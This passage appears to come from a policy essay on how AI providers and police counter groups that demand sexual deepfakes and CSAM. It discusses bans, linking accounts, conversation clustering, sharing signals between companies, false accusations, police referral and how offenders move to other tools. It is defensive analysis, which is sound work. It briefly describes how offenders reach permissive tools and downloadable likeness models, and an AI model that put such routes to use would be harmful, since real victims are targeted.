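Frequent bans hurt innocent users too. If filters mistakenly block 1% of ordinary requests and each block carries a 20% chance of a ban, about 18% of innocent users will lose their accounts within 100 requests. A provider can reasonably use such a high ban rate only for violations that its filters rarely flag by mistake.

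These figures count only the lost accounts, not the legal risk when a provider also reports the user.

### Links between accounts

Someone who loses an account can open another, so a ban works better if the provider recognises the person when they return. If the provider caught half of the nine replacement accounts in the example before their first try, the 39% chance would fall to about 24%.

Many companies are still building the ability to recognise repeat offenders by their behaviour. The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against child sexual exploitation, surveyed 57 of its members for its *Annual transparency report 2025*. Of these, 28 said they identified behaviour typical of repeat offenders, 15 had built models to detect it, and 11 were connecting detection to automatic prevention. Some members also restrict a person's device or network after an investigation, or make the user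 verify the account again. The survey did not measure how often these methods work.

Banning an account does not always keep the user out, as happened in one well-documented case. In February 2026 an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. The company has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public, according to a letter from its vice president of global policy to the Canadian government (O'Leary, 2026).

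Links between accounts can also point to the wrong person, since siblings share computers and students share school networks. A link is a reason to review the other account, but a provider that bans every linked account will ban some family members who did nothing wrong.

Uploaded files can also link accounts. According to Park (2024), an OpenAI letter to two US senators, the company checks almost all uploaded images against digital fingerprints from Take It Down, an NCMEC service for people who appear in sexual images from before they turned 18. OpenAI also notes that it may find the same content in different accounts. When that content is known CSAM, the provider can act against each user, whether or not the users know one another.

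An ordinary photo could be more useful for spotting a group. Members of some Korean rooms passed around a picture of the woman they wanted to target. If five unrelated accounts upload the same private photo and each asks for a sexual edit, their users probably got it from the same place. A provider could look for this by keeping fingerprints of only the photos that users tried to misuse, which is less intrusive than keeping them for every upload. This is a suggestion rather than an established practice.

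### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Following links between accounts can lead to an organised business. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network it calls Storm-2139, whose members used customers' exposed login details to get into AI services and resold the access. Some members built the tools, others adapted and sold them, often in several price tiers, and the buyers made sexual images of celebrities and other forbidden content. Account bans alone would have been a poor response because the accounts belonged to real customers.

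Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in December 2024. A court order let the company seize a website their network depended on. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It was also preparing to refer people to the police.

Members immediately began speculating about who the unnamed defendants were, and some posted personal details about Microsoft's lawyers. Several suspected members emailed those lawyers to blame others in the network. This is roughly what we would expect from the theory of mutual incrimination, because silence protects a member less once an outsider is already collecting names.

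Microsoft calls the effect on members a powerful deterrent. That is plausible, but Microsoft published no count of abusive images before and after the seizure. The network sold access for money, and Microsoft's description doesn't suggest that members had to contribute content. An abuse group would be harder to sue this way, because the AI provider might see only the group's newcomers and never its operator.

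### Similar requests from many accounts

Newcomers who are all given the same instructions by a group may send similar requests. The best-documented tool for finding such patterns is Clio, which Anthropic uses to study conversations with its model Claude. One language model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then sorts summaries with similar meanings into clusters, and another model describes each cluster. For ordinary research, Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts, and a final check removes descriptions containing private information.

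In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% in the right category. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio costs about $49, so expense is unlikely to stop a large provider.

When Anthropic looks for abuse, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts. This is how it found many accounts using an identical, complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. A filter could have caught the sexual content in any one of those conversations, but only comparing the accounts showed that they were working together, which was why Anthropic removed them. In another case, accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic, and no single conversation broke a rule.

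The comparison can also expose weak filters. In one group of conversations about unrestricted role-play with sensitive themes, Anthropic's filters had flagged only 31%.

Still, similar requests don't prove that a group demanded them. Users might have copied a prompt from a public forum or joined a craze like the one around Grok. A contribution requirement would be a better explanation if the users also wanted the same number of pictures by the same date, but staff would still be guessing. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't establish what users intend and say it isn't useful for finding rare behaviour. It might reveal a large room whose members share a template, but it would probably miss a group as small as the Vigilantes.

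### Tips from other platforms

A messaging service may be able to see a group's rule that members must contribute harmful content, while an AI provider sees only the requests members make because of it. Since 2023 the Tech Coalition has run Lantern, a programme through which companies share signals about child sexual exploitation, such as web links, file fingerprints and account details. By the end of 2025 it had 31 participants, including three financial institutions.

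According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, participants shared 983,602 signals that year and took action against about 31,500 accounts as a result. The true number of accounts may be higher, because reporting results is voluntary. Almost all the signals were links or file fingerprints, and only 6,941 (0.7%) were account information, which a provider would need to recognise a person.

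In one case, a tip from Meta led two other companies to act. Meta identified a 17-year-old in Brazil who appeared to have coerced at least two girls into producing CSAM, and to have pressured victims into self-harm and animal cruelty during livestreams. He may have belonged to a wider network. Meta reported him to NCMEC and shared what it knew through Lantern. Roblox then found alternate accounts linked to a user it had already banned, and Discord also banned accounts.

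Lantern had much less to offer on AI in 2025. Participants shared 5,641 signals about AI-made material, up from 327 in 2024, but all were web links from social media companies. The most common were links to services that undress people in photos. Such a link could help an app store remove a service, but it wouldn't help an image generator recognise a newcomer. The Tech Coalition planned a working group for AI companies in 2026.

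In August 2025, Lantern added a category that comes closer to groups like 764, sadistic online exploitation. It received 171 signals by the end of the year, including 99 keywords or AI prompts and 66 pieces of account information. Telegram, which hosted most of the known Korean rooms, isn't among the 24 platforms that participants flagged in 2025, but that doesn't mean no abuse happened there.

The most useful tip for an AI provider would probably be the group's demand, including the kind and number of pictures required and the deadline. The provider could then look for accounts making matching requests. Unless police seize a suspect's phone, combining the two companies' information is the most likely way to show that a set of requests was made to meet a contribution requirement.

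### What report counts can and can't show

OpenAI's reports to NCMEC have risen greatly, according to figures in Park's letter, OpenAI's report for early 2025 and the company's *Trust & transparency* page.

| Period | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

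These numbers don't measure offending. Between the first two periods, reports rose 79-fold but pieces of content only 23-fold, so part of the increase in reports seems to come from how OpenAI divided the content among them. If OpenAI followed its own advice and filed one report per user, the number of reports could fall without any change in what people did.

The scope of the reports may also have changed. Park describes reports about CSAM that people tried to upload to image tools, whereas by September 2025 OpenAI was reporting every upload and request that it found. It also had more ways to find them. Growth in the number of users would also raise the total, which excludes undetected attempts.

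The number of reports also differs from the number of people reported, because OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or file. Google once made over a million reports in half a year but suspended about 270,000 accounts for the content, according to Google's *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*.

The totals are even less informative about groups. According to NCMEC's *The work never stops*, the organization received more than 133,000 reports in 2025 that indicated a link to generative AI but didn't contain enough information to determine how anyone had used it. If a report doesn't show how AI was used, it is unlikely to show whether a group asked for the result.

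### When almost every account is innocent

Suppose 100 of a provider's 10 million accounts belong to newcomers trying to satisfy a group, and a detector catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of all other accounts. It will flag 99 offenders and about 10,000 innocent accounts, so about 1% of its flags will be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, the detector would have to flag only about one innocent account in 100,000.

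Human review helps, but it still leaves many false accusations. If reviewers confirm 90% of the flagged offenders and clear 99% of the flagged innocent users, they will accuse about 100 innocent people and 89 offenders.

A good tip changes the result far more. If it narrows the search to 1,000 accounts, of which 50 belong to offenders, the same detector would flag about 50 offenders and one innocent person, so about 98% of the flagged accounts would belong to offenders. I therefore think a provider should use such detectors to follow up specific evidence, not to scan everyone for people who resemble a newcomer.

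Mistaken flags can harm innocent people. Google reported two fathers to the authorities after each had photographed his sick toddler for a doctor. The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father* reports that Google disabled the account of one of them, Mark from San Francisco, in February 2021. He lost his phone plan and more than a decade of digital records, including pictures of his son's first years. Police investigated him for nearly ten months and concluded that no crime had occurred. The other father, in Houston, lost his email while he was buying a house, according to a 2022 New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

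Police cleared both men, but Google refused to restore Mark's account even after he sent documents showing he had been cleared, according to the digital rights group EFF. Google says that matching files against confirmed CSAM keeps its error rate very low and that users can appeal. The error rate may well be very low for matching, but the fathers' photos were new, so a classifier had to judge them without any information that a doctor was waiting for them.

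A provider can also correctly identify a file as CSAM but misjudge the person who uploaded it. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes an app developer who uploaded a widely used AI training dataset to his Google storage without knowing that it contained CSAM. Google suspended his accounts. He reported the dataset to a child safety organisation, which led to its removal, but he couldn't get back into his accounts for months.

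### How far should a provider look into an account?

An account's history can clear people as well as incriminate them, which is the strongest argument for looking at it. For example, a survivor's description of a fake image may look alarming on its own, but her earlier messages about getting the image taken down can make it obvious that the description is innocent.

However, reviewers rarely look only at the evidence that prompted a search. EFF reports that Google's staff went through Mark's entire collection of family photos, not just the one the software had flagged. People also tell chatbots about their health, relationships and work, and some will stop asking for help if they think staff are reading.

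Tools that hide names reduce the privacy risk but don't remove it. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Anthropic's Clio on artificial medical conversations and found that an outsider could recover private details from up to 65% of the conversations targeted. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research institutions run studies with it (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research*). Anthropic's privacy audit for that project didn't identify any users, but *CLIOPATRA* argues that the audit assumed too weak an attacker. When Anthropic uses the tool to investigate abuse, privacy depends mostly on who may see the results.

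Sharing signals between companies adds another risk, because one company's mistake about a person can lead several others to act on it. Lantern therefore requires each participant to find a violation of its own rules before acting. When the suspect is a minor, companies are supposed to share signals only with the platform directly involved. Participants also promise not to accept signals directly from governments and must disclose within 14 days any official attempt to access the database, according to BSR, a consultancy that assessed the programme's effect on human rights. BSR warned, however, that legal pressure could lead companies to act automatically on every signal they receive.

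A reasonable compromise is to let software look for patterns across accounts and let staff open an account only when there is specific evidence against it. OpenAI says its human reviewers look at possible child abuse cases only after a classifier has flagged them. This keeps staff out of most accounts, but how well it protects users depends on how accurate the classifier is.

### When should a provider tell the police?

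US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual exploitation, including CSAM, to NCMEC, which passes the reports to the police. Companies have far more discretion about reporting violent threats, and probably about reporting many sexual fakes of adults. The Tumbler Ridge case shows how hard it can be to use that discretion well.

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the future attacker's account, and staff reviewed it. They banned the user but didn't contact the police because, O'Leary wrote, they hadn't identified "credible and imminent planning" of violence. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a method or a date. O'Leary added that under the new criteria, the company would refer the same account to the police.

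British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the province's allegation that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police but the company's leaders refused. The province argues that one telephone call could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge attack. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of related claims by victims and families, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia.

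There is a serious argument for a high threshold for referring users to the police. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's article that is otherwise critical of OpenAI, reports the company's statement that referring users too readily could distress young people when officers arrive unannounced. False positives strengthen this concern, because even a good detector would send police to many people who were never going to hurt anyone. But the article also reports that about a dozen employees reviewed this account and that some of them wanted to call the police. If that is accurate, the company had much more information than an automatic flag.

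Outsiders can't judge whether the original decision was reasonable, because the conversations aren't public. British Columbia asked for them and OpenAI refused.

A threshold based on imminent physical harm would also miss much of what abuse groups ask for. A newcomer who wants a degrading fake of an adult soldier is harming her, but he may have no plan to attack anyone. In these cases, the provider could instead consider whether the victim is identifiable and whether there is evidence that others are involved, such as several accounts uploading the same photo. If a child may be acting under orders, the provider's report should include enough of the conversation for police to see the threats, so that they don't treat the child simply as a suspect.

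If the provider bans an account and tells nobody, it also can no longer see what the person does. The group still demands harmful content from them, and the police don't know that anyone is trying to supply it.

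## Where do groups go when a service blocks them?

A newcomer who loses his account with an AI provider may still have a group waiting for pictures. He could try another AI service or a tool without a cautious provider behind it, such as an open-weight model on his own computer or a "nudify" app made to undress people in photos. If neither works, he might offer the group a different kind of contribution or give up.

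The most worrying possibility is that a group that can't get synthetic images will ask members for recordings of real abuse instead. Refusals could then lead to someone being assaulted. No good evidence shows that this has happened, but very little research could have detected it. Much more is known about how people move between websites and tools.

### How often does blocked crime move?

Criminologists call this kind of movement displacement, and they have mostly studied it in streets, shops and homes. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. Of the more than 570 checks for side effects in these evaluations, about 26% found signs of displacement and 27% found the opposite, a "diffusion of benefits", in which crime also fell in places or ways the project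 hadn't targeted. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, the amount of crime displaced was usually smaller than the amount prevented.

Guerette's guide for police, *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (2009), breaks the results down by what the offender changes. The examples in the table show what each change might look like for a newcomer after an AI service refuses them.

| What changes | Example for a newcomer | Checks | Signs of displacement |
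|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Opens an account with another AI service | 272 | 23% |
| Crime | Records abuse instead of making an image | 140 | 26% |
| Target | Uses a photo of a different woman | 80 | 33% |
| Method | Runs a model at home | 49 | 22% |
| Time | Waits for a rate limit to reset | 31 | 36% |

The percentages measure how often researchers saw any sign of displacement, not how many offenders switched. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which hosts the evaluations, warns that many had designs too weak for confident conclusions. However, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies covering larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon.

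These results probably don't apply well to AI tools. A burglar who moves to another district has to travel there and learn the area, whereas a newcomer whom one website refuses can open another in seconds. Switching to recorded abuse is much harder, because the newcomer needs access to a victim and must be willing to hurt them. We should therefore expect many people to switch tools and far fewer to switch from synthetic images to recorded abuse.

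Guerette's guide also distinguishes "benign" displacement, in which the new crime does less harm than the old one, from "malign" displacement, in which it does more. A little malign displacement could outweigh a lot of benign displacement, so knowing the share of people who move isn't enough to judge a refusal.

### Other services and uncontrolled tools

More permissive services are easy to find. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a map of the technologies behind fake intimate images, notes that nudify apps advertise on large social media platforms. It also describes how US attorneys general complained that searches quickly led people to such apps and to lists of the best ones, and asked search engines to show warnings and direct people elsewhere. These changes could make the apps harder for beginners to find, but new members may get a link from the group.

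Downloadable models are an even harder problem. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share image models. Most were small add-ons that teach a general image model to draw one particular person. Users downloaded them almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. The paper also looked more closely at about 2,000 models of real people on Civitai and a second site, Hugging Face, and found that 96% depicted women. Not all of these women were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

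Hawkins and colleagues studied the models' labels and download counts but didn't make any images with them. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", and far fewer had an openly pornographic tag, though uploaders had reason to avoid such tags because Civitai banned sexual images of real people. The download counts therefore show how easily people could get such models, but they don't measure how many abusive images people made. A newcomer could also make a model of someone he knows, since some creators said they needed only about 20 photos.

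Civitai later banned all models of real people. According to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), journalists found that about 5,000 of the models had moved to Hugging Face. That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, which suggests that only some of the models moved. But the comparison covers only one other site, and people who had already downloaded a model could keep it and share it privately. A ban like this probably does more to stop people who start looking afterwards than people whose groups already have copies.

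### What happened after MrDeepfakes closed

Reddit's ban on its deepfakes forum led to the creation of MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known websites for sexual deepfakes, which opened a week later. Its operators closed it on 5 May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had cut it off. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them on request.

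In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether these two events reduced activity on three other websites. Using a method called synthetic control, they compared each section devoted to fakes with a weighted mix of other pornographic sections on the same site that had followed the same trend before the events. The mix served as an estimate of what would have happened to the fakes section without the events.

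Activity rose above the estimate on all three sites. One large forum, which Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro call Website A, had 737 extra posts and 111 extra newly active contributors a week. Website B had about 103 extra posts a week tagged "AI-generated", but no significant change under two related tags. The biggest increase was 3,294 extra posts a week on 4chan's "Adult Requests" board. They read the text of 1,000 posts that started threads there, and 86.1% requested sexual fakes. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, such as classmates, coworkers and girlfriends.

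This is the best evidence that closing a major site doesn't stop the activity, but weaker evidence that the site's users moved to other sites. Over its seven years, MrDeepfakes averaged only about 134 posts a week, so its former users would have had to become far more active to explain the increase on Website A alone. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro didn't follow individual people between sites. Better AI tools could also have made fakes more popular everywhere, and a comparison with ordinary pornography wouldn't remove that effect.

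The timing raises doubts too. Activity on Website A began to rise in March, before either event, perhaps because of new British rules. The 4chan board had been offline for part of April. It ranked first among the boards compared, but there were so few that it had a one in ten chance of doing so by coincidence. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also saw no sign that the sites were removing fakes, so they tested the effect of announcing a law more than the effect of enforcing it.

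The 4chan request board closed in May 2026, the month the TAKE IT DOWN Act's rules for platforms took effect. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn*, published that September, describes growing interest in private image-making on the site's technology board. A search for 41 terms related to AI image-making found more than 36,000 posts between 20 May and 8 September. Discussion increased in late June and peaked in early August. Users shared dozens of guides to AI tools, and some who replied said they wanted to make sexual fakes of real people.

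Many of the 36,000 posts had nothing to do with abuse, and better models could explain some of the increase. But if people do move from asking strangers for images to making their own, they leave fewer traces for researchers or police to find. Making their own images would also suit groups that require contributions, because a newcomer can make the images at home and send them straight to the group.

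None of these websites was refusing requests as an AI provider does, and their users mostly didn't need pictures to get into a group. There seem to be no studies that track what people try after one AI service refuses them. When Grok was restricted in January 2026, its own website stayed more permissive than its account on X, so people could switch to the website, but this doesn't show how many did.

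### Would a group demand recorded abuse instead?

Groups could switch to recorded abuse in two ways. A newcomer who can't make a synthetic image might record abuse instead, without any change in the group's rules. Or the group's operator might change the rules, either because too few newcomers can meet them or because synthetic images have become too easy to make.

The Korean rooms of August 2024 are the closest known case of groups changing their rules under pressure. Asia Economy reported stricter entry checks within a week of the scandal breaking. The operators were reacting to publicity and the police, not to a shortage of AI images, which bots were still selling cheaply. One of the strictest rooms even demanded a collection of deepfakes. The case suggests that operators can change entry rules within days, but it doesn't show that they moved from synthetic content to recorded abuse.

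Another Korean case shows how close the two crimes can be. The Star's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (2025) describes four offenders who used lies to pressure victims into making real explicit content. They produced 79 illegal recordings in ten months. Nothing in the report suggests that an AI tool had refused them or that a group had demanded the recordings.

Better evidence would be a seized conversation in which a newcomer says an AI tool won't make the picture and the operator asks for something else. Police may already have such conversations on suspects' phones. Without them, we can only work out how often operators would have to do this for refusals to do more harm than good.

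Suppose that each synthetic contribution does 1 unit of harm and each recording of abuse does *h* units. After a refusal, a share *q* of newcomers give up, a share *m* switch to recorded abuse, and the rest get the same images elsewhere. The average harm per newcomer is then

1 − q + m(h − 1),

so refusals reduce harm only if q > m(h − 1). If a recording does 50 times as much harm and 1% of newcomers switch, more than 49% must give up. If only one newcomer in a thousand switches, about 5% is enough. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *q* or *m*.

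Refusals could lead to the abuse of real victims, but the uncontrolled tools that weaken refusals also make this less likely. A newcomer who can run a model at home has no need to find a victim, and an operator whose newcomers keep sending synthetic images has no shortage to react to. The risk would be greater if governments and companies closed nearly every source of synthetic images, or if a group had wanted proof of real abuse all along. If the group had always wanted such proof, though, an AI provider's refusal wouldn't be the reason for the demand.

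The formula leaves out the people an unrestricted service would attract, so even if some newcomers did switch, it wouldn't follow that providers should make the images.

### Who gives up?

Research on banned online communities suggests that many people don't follow a group to its new site. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied two Reddit communities that set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them. One supported Donald Trump, and the other was for "incels", men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. The study used more than 6 million posts to compare the 120 days before and after each move.

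Compared with the earlier average, daily posts fell by 55% in the Trump community and 73% in the incel community, and fewer new people joined. By matching usernames, the researchers found that the people who moved had been much more active than the average member. In the incel community, they had averaged about 320 posts on Reddit during the earlier period, compared with about 20 for all users. They posted less after moving, so the ban doesn't seem to have energised them. But the Trump community's posts about its usual targets became more hostile, at least at first.

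The harassment forum Kiwi Farms lost people in a similar way. In 2022, after its members targeted a Canadian activist, a series of technology companies stopped providing the services that kept the forum online. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) found that some activity moved briefly to Telegram and that the forum returned within weeks, with posts, active users and traffic all down by about half. Roughly 87% of casual users left, compared with half of the core members.

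These communities lost their meeting place, while a refused newcomer loses only a tool and can still try to join the group. Their members also mostly talked, and anyone could join without committing a crime. We can therefore infer little from the size of the drop about how many newcomers would give up after a refusal. The pattern of who leaves is more likely to be similar, since a curious newcomer has fewer friends and less status to lose than a regular.

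### Closing the group's rooms

The Korean rooms came back faster than Kiwi Farms. Asia Economy counted 19 large deepfake rooms that disappeared in the five days from 24 August 2024, although the activist who had collected their addresses said two were still open. Operators deleted rooms themselves to avoid the police, and some reopened under the same name within days. One room had added "Season 7" to its title to show it was back after six deletions. Reopened rooms grew within a day to more than ten sub-rooms, organised by region and university.

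We don't know how many members returned each time. Kiwi Farms, for example, kept its name but lost roughly half its users. Repeated closures could make people less willing to contribute, because membership is worth less if the room and a newcomer's rank in it may disappear next week. But closures could also increase the number of contributions if the operator demands a new batch of pictures at every reopening.

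Soranet, the Korean site that rewarded voyeuristic images, lasted much longer. Korea's communications regulator tried to block access more than 200 times, according to Cha and colleagues. The administrators kept changing the web address and announcing the new one on Twitter. They also moved the servers between countries, and went to the Netherlands after Korean police announced a crackdown in November 2015, as The Korea Times reported.

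Blocking Soranet's address left the site running. On 1 April 2016, Dutch authorities shut down its core server, and Korean police booked 62 people, including advertisers and the operators of forums within the site (Kim, 2016, *Police shut down nation's largest porn site server*). Soranet closed for good that June, after 17 years.

Asia Economy's *Operators of Large-Scale Obscene Material Site That Absorbed "Soranet Members"* describes a site that took in former Soranet users and grew to 6,300 members before police referred its operators to prosecutors in 2026. That is less than 1% of Soranet's million or more users, but others could have gone to different sites, and many were probably inactive by 2016. Cha and colleagues conclude that the closure left the wider system of abuse in place. Closing Soranet probably reduced what one site could do, but it took far too long and didn't prevent the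 Telegram rooms that followed.

### Going after the people who run the groups

The few people who do most of the posting on a forum are obvious targets. In *Child sexual abuse material networks on the darkweb*, Van der Bruggen (2023) used more than 400,000 posts from seized forums to sort members into six groups by posting history. The most active group, the "managers", made up 0.8% of members and averaged 1,636 posts each, while the least active made up 58.8% and averaged two. By these averages, the managers wrote about 11 times as many posts in total as the least active group.

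Van der Bruggen also used network analysis, which maps who replies to whom, to identify administrators and other important members. The map also showed that new members had to write a post and contribute some content to be admitted. Administrators with technical skills look like the best targets for removal, because few people have both those skills and a sexual interest in children. This inference is reasonable, but van der Bruggen didn't observe what happened when such an administrator was removed.

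Other researchers have simulated removals by deleting people or websites from a map of a network and checking how much of the rest stays connected. Van der Bruggen cites several studies in which targeted removals did much more damage than random ones. But in a simulation, nobody recruits a replacement unless the researchers build that in. She also cites an estimate that arresting the biggest contributors on file-sharing networks could reduce the number of available CSAM files by up to 30%. The effect might be smaller on a forum, where members can keep and repost a file after police arrest the person who first shared it.

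*Unravelling the dynamics of child sexual exploitation material circulation* (Divakarmurthy, Requião da Cunha and colleagues, 2024) analysed a darkweb forum that Brazil's federal police had investigated. The forum's 9,280 users made 9,367 posts and viewed posts more than 6.2 million times, or about 670 views per post, so a single contribution can reach many people. Most people who posted did so only a few times. The investigation led to almost 70 arrests and the rescue of six children. The rescues are a clear benefit even if every other user found a new forum, but the study doesn't measure where those users went.

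Arrests may also discourage people whom the police never reach. During the Korean crackdown, daily reports of deepfake sex crimes fell 84%, from 17.57 in the second week of September 2024 to 2.86 in late October, according to The Korea Times (2024). But the September figure came just after the scandal, when many victims were probably reporting older crimes, and South Korea also made it illegal that October to possess or view such material.

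The longer-term record is mixed. The Korea Herald reported that a national operation from November 2024 to October 2025 led to 3,557 suspects in all kinds of online sex crime, 221 of whom police took into custody. Police recorded 1,553 deepfake cases during the operation, or about 4.3 a day, a higher rate than in late October 2024 but far lower than in September 2024. At a forum in August 2026, officials still said that overseas platforms and easy AI tools were making the crimes harder to punish (The Korea Times, *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*, 2026).

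Getting a platform to cooperate with police can help more than closing its chat rooms. According to figures presented at that forum, Korean police had sent 26,697 data requests to foreign messaging services and platforms. Asia Economy reported that Telegram began cooperating in October 2024 and that police caught the leader of the Vigilantes the following January. The newspaper presents the arrest as a result of that cooperation, though the order of events doesn't prove it.

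Based on the Kiwi Farms case, Vu and colleagues similarly think that cutting a scattered community off from its service providers one by one is unlikely to work unless the authorities also arrest or otherwise stop the people who maintain it. Arrests have limits too, since the online drug trade split into several smaller markets after the FBI closed Silk Road. But a new operator has to rebuild the members' trust, which an old operator who reopens a room can keep.

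Infiltration can give police the names they need for those arrests, but according to van der Bruggen, administrators sometimes shut down their own forums because they suspect that police are inside. A shutdown may protect some children for a while, but it can also destroy evidence, and members often belong to several forums and can move to another. Police who are already inside a forum therefore have a difficult choice. They can close it quickly, which stops the sharing there, or stay long enough to identify the people in charge while members go on harming victims.
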